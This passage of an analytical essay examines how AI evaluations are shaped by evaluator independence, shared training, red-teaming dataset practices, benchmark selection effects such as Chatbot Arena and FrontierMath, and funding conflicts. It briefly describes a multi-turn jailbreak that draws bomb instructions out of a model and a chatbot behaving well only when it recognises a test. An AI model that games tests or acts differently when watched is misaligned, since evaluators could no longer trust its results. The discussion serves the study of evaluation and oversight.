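OpenAI has reason to be cautious. Assessors would see designs that are valuable to competitors, and some evaluators work with several developers. METR, for example, has also been investigating incidents at Anthropic. CNA reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". OpenAI also argues that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

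These concerns justify some restrictions better than others. Supervised computers and redacted technical details directly reduce the risk of a leak. It is less clear why security requires the company to choose which employees may speak, since assessors who have signed a confidentiality agreement could hear about a skipped test without learning any secret design. OpenAI could reply that it can't predict what employees will say, and that engineers who talk freely about a test may reveal the design being tested. That might justify having a security officer set ground rules for the conversation, but it is a weaker argument for requiring the company's approval before the conversation can happen.

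The strongest criticism, made by the blog thezvi, is that none of the four assessments focuses on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI itself had suggested in September that assessors ask whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case. The blog still called the four organisations credible and welcomed the agreements as a first step. Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what investigators examine. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it objected to are public.

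The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni said that before he left, evaluators were already negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had publicly committed to much more, and he said nobody had a good answer. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September, whose terms are weaker than Altman's promise.

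METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its one training run, so it could find a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not thought to look for. If OpenAI then added a test for it, that would be second-level uptake. Transluce could reach the first two levels even more directly, because its task is to find faults and gaps in OpenAI's tests. Goodfire could help repair a model without changing any test.

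As OpenAI and the assessors have described the agreements, none of the four assessors can veto a release. To influence a release, an assessor would have to persuade OpenAI's leaders, or publish something that customers, lawmakers or the company's board could not ignore. The second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027 would come closest to the release decision, because Transluce would receive information on how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready. Transluce could also learn whether a bad result had ever delayed a model.

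## How shared training narrows the choice of tests

Outside assessors can examine a company's tests closely and still miss the same problems as its staff, because many assessors learned the work in the same places as the staff did. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she started METR. Evaluators who change employers are free of some pressures, but they still look for the problems they learned to look for.

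Shared training can narrow a field's tests in several ways. Students learn which problems are interesting along with the methods for solving them, so a problem that suits none of those methods can seem vague or outside their field. Once they start work, they reuse one another's datasets to save time. When they later review papers and interview job applicants, they may prefer people whose work resembles their own. For example, a researcher who studied medical chatbots by sitting with patients in a clinic might struggle to impress a panel that expects a new algorithm. There is evidence on dataset reuse and on who works with whom, but the claim about reviewing and hiring, though plausible, rests more on general experience of academic life than on studies of AI evaluators.

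### Ten evaluators who count as two

Suppose ten evaluators each estimate what share of overdoses the medicine chatbot will miss, and a manager averages their estimates. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. But if all ten learned to ignore patients who write in broken English, they will all tend to guess too low, and averaging won't help much.

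The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if one evaluator's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if the errors always match. A group of *n* evaluators is then worth

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For ten evaluators with *r* = 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If the errors of *n* evaluators each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For *m* independent evaluators, the variance would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

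| Correlation between errors | 10 evaluators count as | 100 evaluators count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 it stays below two however many evaluators a company hires. An eleventh evaluator with the same training would raise the number from 1.82 to 1.83. Someone whose errors were just as large but unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.8 if the manager gave the newcomer's estimate about 35% of the weight. Averaging all eleven estimates equally would lose most of that gain, raising the number only to about 2.2.

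The 0.5 is only an illustration. A company could estimate its own figure by asking evaluators to predict the failure rates of older products whose real rates it now knows. The formula applies only to estimates. In a search for flaws, people who all look in the same places find nothing new, as with the two testers who found the same 60%. In both estimates and searches, people's agreement can be mistaken for confirmation, as it can when model judges share errors.

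### Who builds red-team datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose adversarial tests, based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse prompt collections for red-teaming language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with anyone from another field, although one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

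Nineteen of the 22 tested single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, which leave out dangers that develop during a conversation. One of the other three had studied how a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may explain it after several messages that conceal the purpose. A single exchange also can't represent the frightened parent who rejects every suggestion to call a doctor, because the chatbot's first reply to her may be good.

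Twenty participants treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and looked for efficient ways to find the ones that break a model. They judged a method by how often its attacks succeeded and how varied those attacks were. The other two treated it as classification, which means defining a kind of bad answer in advance, such as hate speech, and checking which answers fit.

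Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to discipline. They say that people trained in reinforcement learning see a search problem, while people trained in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, see a classification problem. The participants' descriptions of their own expertise support this only weakly. Four participants listed machine learning or reinforcement learning, so at least 16 of the 20 who used search listed something else. Fourteen listed language models or NLP, but only two of them used classification.

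The evidence fits a narrower version of the claim better. Five participants named NLP itself, and both of the people who used classification were among them. If background made no difference, both would come from that group of five about 4% of the time. But 22 people can be grouped in many ways, and some grouping will often produce a coincidence like this. The other three NLP specialists treated red-teaming as a search. Only two people used classification, so a single different interview could have changed the result.

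Other explanations are possible. One of the two had come across an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, and decided to study their conversations. Anyone with that material might have sorted it into types of abuse, whatever their training. Searchers may also have copied the method they saw in most published papers. That would still narrow the choice of tests, but through fashion rather than education.

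All the study's participants had trained in computer science, so it can't test the broader claim that this training narrows the choice of tests. Researchers could test that claim by giving nurses, lawyers and computer scientists the same chatbot and comparing their test plans. In the Singapore exercise, linguists and sociologists added caste to an American list of biases, which suggests the plans would differ, though those experts also came from different countries.

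The results provide little evidence about companies' own red teams. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found participants through public datasets and papers, and only three of the 16 people they invited from industry took part. Company staff can test unreleased models and may be able to consult colleagues in law or medicine.

### Borrowed datasets

Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, some because they found little else available and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that used the same data. In doing so, they also adopted the dataset creators' decisions about what counts as harm. Two used AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts questions into 14 categories of harm. He found that most of its 100 or more harmful actions were rewordings of the same few.

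Users of a dataset can change it. In a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one participant removed 100 prompts about copyright from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with the labels, but participants rarely challenged the definitions they had inherited. If a popular dataset contains no messages in broken English, ten papers that reuse it will all leave out patients who write that way, and a reader could mistake their similar results for ten independent confirmations.

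This habit is much older than chatbots. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argued that a popular archive of datasets had drawn too much research towards classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). It quoted a journal editor who observed in 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on the archive's data without regard to any larger task. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) reported that 78.3% of the research papers it examined from Facebook, Google and Microsoft used open datasets.

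Researchers also tended to use the same open datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among language datasets with first reported results in 2018, as many papers used the most popular 22% as used all the rest. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues traced more than half of the dataset uses they counted to datasets from twelve institutions. These studies predate today's models and mostly concern tests of ordinary performance, so they describe the culture that red-teamers inherited rather than what red-teamers do now.

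People in that culture also value some kinds of work more than others. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The papers commonly appealed to values such as performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Similarly, one of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants did not much like work on rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. Rewriting 200 patient messages in broken English would be this kind of work, and it might reveal a dangerous fault without producing anything conference reviewers would consider new.

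### What the field's tests leave out

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count of what benchmarks omit. It coded 997 benchmarks for six conditions that make work in an organisation difficult, such as information held by other people, decisions that need approval, and colleagues with conflicting interests. It classed 522 as prominent because they appeared in industry indices, won recognition at leading conferences or featured in several developers' reports. The creators of only 118 of these (23%) claimed to include any of the six conditions.

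One of their examples is a nurse who can't give a routine dose of medicine until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. A typical benchmark would supply the patient's details and ask for the right dose. A hospital version of the medicine chatbot could answer every such question correctly and still tell the nurse to give the dose before the pharmacist had checked it. Only 27 of the 522 prominent benchmarks involved authority, and only four included colleagues who held information the model needed.

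Shared training could explain part of this gap, but the people who write benchmarks have probably given some thought to organisations, since papers for 60% of the prominent benchmarks mentioned at least one of the six conditions. They may know what they are leaving out and keep the familiar format because it is practical. Barres and colleagues point out that a test is harder to score reliably and fairly when other people can change the situation while it runs.

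The format can also change. Only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 included any of the conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Some of this increase occurred because selection for the indices increasingly favours tests of AI agents. There are more tests of organisational work outside the best-known set. Barres and colleagues also coded 523 benchmarks about organisations or games, a few of them prominent, and 77% included at least one condition.

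An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the coding by reading descriptions of the benchmarks, not the test files. A second run on 40 benchmarks agreed with the first on 94% of the relevant labels, which shows that the model was consistent but not necessarily correct. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests and could profit from demand for new tests. The study also counts working conditions, not harms, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks overlook patients with poor English.

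### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Researchers who study AI's dangers disagree about which harms to test for first. One group, usually called *AI safety*, prioritizes catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. The other, usually called *AI ethics*, prioritizes harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two groups to different intellectual influences. AI safety took its first questions from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most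 good with limited resources, encouraged many people to work on these problems. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers are more likely to ask whose interests a system serves, and to treat a failure as the product of an unequal society as well as a faulty program.

These backgrounds can lead researchers to write different tests for the medicine chatbot, and even an excellent researcher in one field might never write the other field's tests. A safety researcher might test whether the chatbot would help someone poison a city's water, or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. An ethics researcher might compare its advice to patients of different races, or ask whether a clinic plans to use it to replace nurses in poor districts.

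Funding probably reinforces the difference. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped start the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also describes the two communities as having different funding priorities, but gives no figures. It is hard to show that money changed anyone's choice of test, because funders tend to pick people who already share their concerns.

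Professional networks are easier to study. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

However, the study labelled authors in a way that exaggerates the separation. It scored each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, so an author counted as purely safety or purely ethics only if all their papers did. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have changed at least one of their labels. The study also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, which does not suggest two separate groups. It is reasonable evidence that few papers combine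 the two subjects, but weaker evidence that safety and ethics researchers avoid each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model rate how far 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers engaged with the other community's concerns. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational, with ethics papers more likely to be confrontational than safety papers. Some disengaged papers may have had no reason to mention the other side because they addressed narrow technical questions. But the result suggests that the two communities argue much more in public than in research papers, and that most researchers work on their own tests without addressing the other side.

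When the two sides do argue, the ethics side mainly objects that talk of unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. The safety side replies that ethicists' demands for "justice" or "inclusion" are often too vague for an engineer to build or test. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, critics at their worst accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, or dismiss ethicists as denying what AI can do.

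Whether attention to catastrophic risks takes away from present harms depends on the resource being divided. A red team with one week loses an hour of testing dosing advice for every hour it spends on biological weapons. Public concern seems to work differently. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi found in survey experiments that reading about catastrophic risks did not make people less worried about present ones. Research funding for catastrophic risks may or may not reduce funding for present harms, because a donor who cares only about human extinction might not otherwise have paid for work on discrimination.

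The charge of vagueness is true of only some ethics research. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, reported error rates for darker-skinned women that any engineer could reproduce. Safety researchers also have trouble with definitions, since testers can disagree about whether a model deceived someone or made a mistake.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both sides worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce and weak oversight, and recommended that the two sides work on such problems together, including through joint red-teaming. A chatbot that gave careful advice only when it recognised a test would mislead both the person checking for deception and the person checking for unequal treatment. But joint work would not settle how a small team should divide its time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with its threshold of thousands of deaths, reflects one answer. Anyone who wants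 dosing errors to count equally would have to change the company's priorities, not just add a test.

### The case against shared benchmarks

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that relying on popular benchmarks is unjust as well as narrow. A high score brings a laboratory prestige, citations and trust, so researchers aim for high scores on the benchmarks that others recognise. Competing at the top is expensive, and the organisations that can afford it increasingly also create the best-known benchmarks. Everyone else must work on problems these organisations have chosen or risk being ignored. For instance, a researcher who builds a careful test of medical advice in Khmer may get little attention if the famous benchmarks are in English.

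Branford and Kraft describe the resulting harms using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression. Larger laboratories benefit from smaller ones' work (*exploitation*), some researchers can't take part (*marginalisation*), and others take part without any say over the rules (*powerlessness*). One group's standards also come to look like neutral facts (*cultural imperialism*). These harms don't require bad intentions, because each researcher who uses a popular benchmark has a sensible reason to. Branford and Kraft still call the injustice avoidable, because the most powerful laboratories could change the system and have not.

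A reader can accept the paper's claim about narrowing without accepting the word "oppression", which may seem strong for the troubles of researchers who could find other well-paid work. The paper does not measure how many good projects failed for lack of a recognised benchmark. To support the claim about narrowing, Branford and Kraft cite earlier research, including a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition at all. They go too far in concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless", because a test can predict real performance even if its makers never defined their terms, though someone would have to check that it does.

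Shared methods also have advantages. If three companies each wrote their own test and each reported that its medicine chatbot caught 98% of overdoses, a hospital could not compare the chatbots. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers run benchmarks repeatedly while building a model because the tests are quick and fairly cheap.

Shared tests are also easier to correct. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, and one audit helped everyone who used them. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) lists other research that caught models cheating on benchmarks and found errors in how benchmarks generate their questions, but objects that such work only reacts to faults after they appear. Longino's conditions support this defence up to a point, since critics must share some standards with the people they criticise. Branford and Kraft also write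 that science will always need shared standards, and ask that people with different and conflicting perspectives help choose and test them.

These advantages mostly concern errors in the tests a field already has. A thousand people using the same overdose benchmark will probably discover a wrong dose in the answer key, because they can check the key. They are much less likely to notice that no patient in it writes in broken English, because leaving those patients out doesn't make any question look wrong. A company could keep the shared benchmark for comparisons and reserve part of its testing budget for people with other training, who would write their own tests before seeing the standard ones. It should report their results separately, because averaging could hide a fault that only they found.

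## How commercial incentives shape what is tested and published

A company that pays people trained in other fields to write their own tests is spending money to find faults that could delay its product. A rival that skips those tests may release sooner and have fewer faults to report. This competitive pressure can limit the money and time a company gives to testing and affect which tests it runs. It can also influence which results the company publishes, which outside evaluators it chooses, and how it pays them. These effects need different remedies. For example, paying evaluators from a common fund won't make a company publish the results of tests it ran itself.

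### Money and time

AI companies publish little about what they spend on testing. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but didn't give their own figures, and xAI did not reply. The count covers several kinds of safety work, so it doesn't show how many people run tests.

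The time evaluators get is easier to observe. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. Too little time can change what evaluators test as well as how thoroughly they test it. SecureBio, which had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment. A team with four days to test the medicine chatbot will probably use the tests it already has, which are unlikely to include patients who write in broken English.

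### Which harms get attention

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders report about seven topics, such as bias and environmental costs. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. A report got 0 for a topic it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

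That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a study that ignored bias was unlikely to be included as a study of bias, whereas a developer's report that ignored bias got 0. The differences between topics are more informative. The averages below are calculated from the study's quarterly figures for developers' release reports, which give a lower overall average of 0.56.

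| Topic | Average score (0 to 3) | Explanation in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Companies fear for their reputation, and this is easier to measure |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 | Less closely tied to reputation |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Hard to measure, and politically awkward |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Figures could make the company look bad |
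| Financial costs | 0.54 | None specific to this topic |
| Privacy | 0.28 | Few reliable methods |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | Neglected and hard to measure |

Some of these gaps exist because nobody has a good test, but that can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do. By the same calculation, its average score fell from 1.71 for models released in 2022 to 0.23 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. The two periods include different developers, but Reuel and colleagues also found that some companies reported less over time. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release.

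The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports. The study scored only what developers published, so it cannot distinguish tests they never ran from results they withheld. It also excluded subjects such as biological weapons, on which some developers report at length.

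Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to the medicine chatbot can send it messages in broken English, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid data labellers. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese, so less famous models get little scrutiny from anyone.

Developers also influence outside research by paying for it. In 2024, Anthropic offered to fund third parties to build new evaluations and said it wanted ones that measured the safety levels in its own policy, according to PYMNTS's *AI Evaluation Initiative Could Boost Commercial Adoption*. A test of everyday dosing advice would have been hard to fit to that description. But a developer's money can also widen the range of tests. Anthropic has offered $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, including tests that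 any developer can use. Grant recipients work independently, though Anthropic chose the subject.

### Publishing the best of ten

A company can mislead readers with accurate results if it publishes only the best ones. Suppose it builds ten versions of the medicine chatbot and tests each on the 1,000 pharmacy questions. Every version would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run, but its score on any particular 1,000 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

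If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution and each version's luck is independent of the others', the highest of *n* scores will on average lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

E(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

φ(*x*) is the density of the normal distribution at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single score falls below *x*. The formula adds up every way one of the *n* versions can score *x* while the other *n* − 1 score less.

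| Versions tested | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 82.5% |

Two points may be enough to overtake a competitor in a ranking. If the company tested the winning version on 1,000 new questions, its average score would fall back to 80%.

Trying several versions and releasing the best can have a much larger effect when a test has a pass mark. Suppose a test contains 200 patient messages describing overdoses and allows two misses. A chatbot that overlooks 3% of overdoses will pass about 6% of the time. If a company tests ten such versions and the results are independent, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because choosing the best version is ordinary engineering. To interpret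 the result, readers need to know how many versions the company tried or how the chosen one did on a fresh test.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, centred on this kind of selection. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The platform turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means voters can be expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

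*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, analysed about two million of these contests. It reported that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model under different names, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the platform's data, which could help them train models to please its voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised.

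The platform replied that it had announced its policy on private tests in 2024 and that all developers could use them. It disputed some of the figures and rejected a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. It saw nothing unfair in a developer finding and releasing the version people like best.

Each side was partly right, because a version can be rated highest through luck, because voters like it better, or both. If luck gave each rating a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-rated of ten equally good versions would gain only about 8 points, and new votes after release would remove this advantage. A much larger gain requires versions that voters like better. The rating is then a fair measure of what voters like, but many readers take the ranking as a guide to general quality, and a version chosen because voters like it may be no better at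 recognising an overdose.

When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised the second-place LMArena rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it later. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the two versions differed, and it tightened its rules.

After the paper appeared, the platform said that if a developer had tested ten or more versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct for lucky scores but not for versions built to please voters. Singh and colleagues had also asked the platform to limit the number of private versions and publish all of those versions' ratings. The platform refused to publish ratings for models that the public could not use. It has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers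 and others, so it may rank models made by some of its customers.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the benchmark on which it will report a score. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

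No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate. But a company that can see the problems could benefit without training on them, for instance by choosing the version of a model that solves the most. The public release of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and that the two tests had used different sets of problems. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the December score was dishonest, but outsiders had no way to check it.

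Epoch AI conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. It arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part. It now also publishes a list of clients, including xAI for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Readers who know about such payments can treat a result with more caution, although they still can't tell whether, or how much, the money affected it.

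### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the best-known evaluator, refuses money from developers. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face breach, and that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR received $13.6 million in all of 2024.

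METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Refusing money can make hiring harder. Barnes also wrote that a shortage of funds limited METR's recruiting while pay at AI companies was rising rapidly.

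METR depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and for free use of their products. According to NPR, it has disclosed that both give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close friends or partners at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

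Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up. METR has the highest level, while SecureBio has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. An evaluator waiting for that decision has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it receives no money.

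Even an unpaid evaluator does not control what the public sees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding it could make AI development safer and also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

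Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. For-profit evaluators need paying customers, and their incentives depend on who those customers are. Hospitals choosing a medical chatbot would want to know its faults, so an evaluator that sold its reports to hospitals would have good reason to find them. An evaluator working for the chatbot's developer could lose its next contract over an unfavourable report.

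### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, although it said in the announcement that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

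Anthropic already had a business relationship with Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a business group to help large organisations adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell their services. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. The OpenAI partnership matters because Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

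A month after choosing Accenture, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it meets this standard. With annual revenue of around $70 billion, it could survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small non-profit that lost its one large client might have to close. But the people who run the joint business group could lose a great deal, and in their open letter of September, evaluators asked for no other significant commercial business between an evaluator and the company it assesses. The two companies could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping Faculty's staff and pay separate from the group that sells Claude. NPR noted that their press releases did not address the conflict.

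The choice of Accenture also affects which tests are likely to be run. Anthropic praised the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. People with that background may notice that a model leaks a client's documents sooner than they notice how it treats a frightened parent at home.

Financial auditing shows how such arrangements can go wrong. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. No equivalent rule covers AI evaluators. But one scandal cannot show how often payment distorts audits, because the honest audits of the same period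 attracted no attention.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 factories.

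In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from independent institutions repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories chose and paid their auditors as before, and the researchers had some of those auditors' readings checked too.

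Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, although the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. About 29% of all pollution readings falsely showed that a factory had complied. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

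Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. The difference must therefore come largely from the conditions they worked under, not from more honest auditors in the treatment group.

A simple calculation shows why the changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a false report earns an auditor a gain *G*, mainly from future contracts, and a check exposes it with probability *q*, at a cost *L* to the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money will report truthfully if

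*q* × *L* > *G*.

If inspectors check one report in five and always detect a false one, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter false reporting. Random assignment and central payment make the gain much smaller because the factory can't reward the auditor with another contract. A modest penalty may then be enough. The experiment introduced the main changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

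### From factories to AI models

The Gujarat case gives good reason to worry whenever a company chooses and pays its own examiner, because the incentive isn't specific to pollution. It also suggests that recruiting honest evaluators is not enough. Back-checks would be possible for some AI tests. If an evaluator reported that the medicine chatbot had missed two of 200 overdoses, a second team could send the same messages to the same version and count again. The answers would vary from run to run, so the second team would have to allow for chance before calling the first report false.

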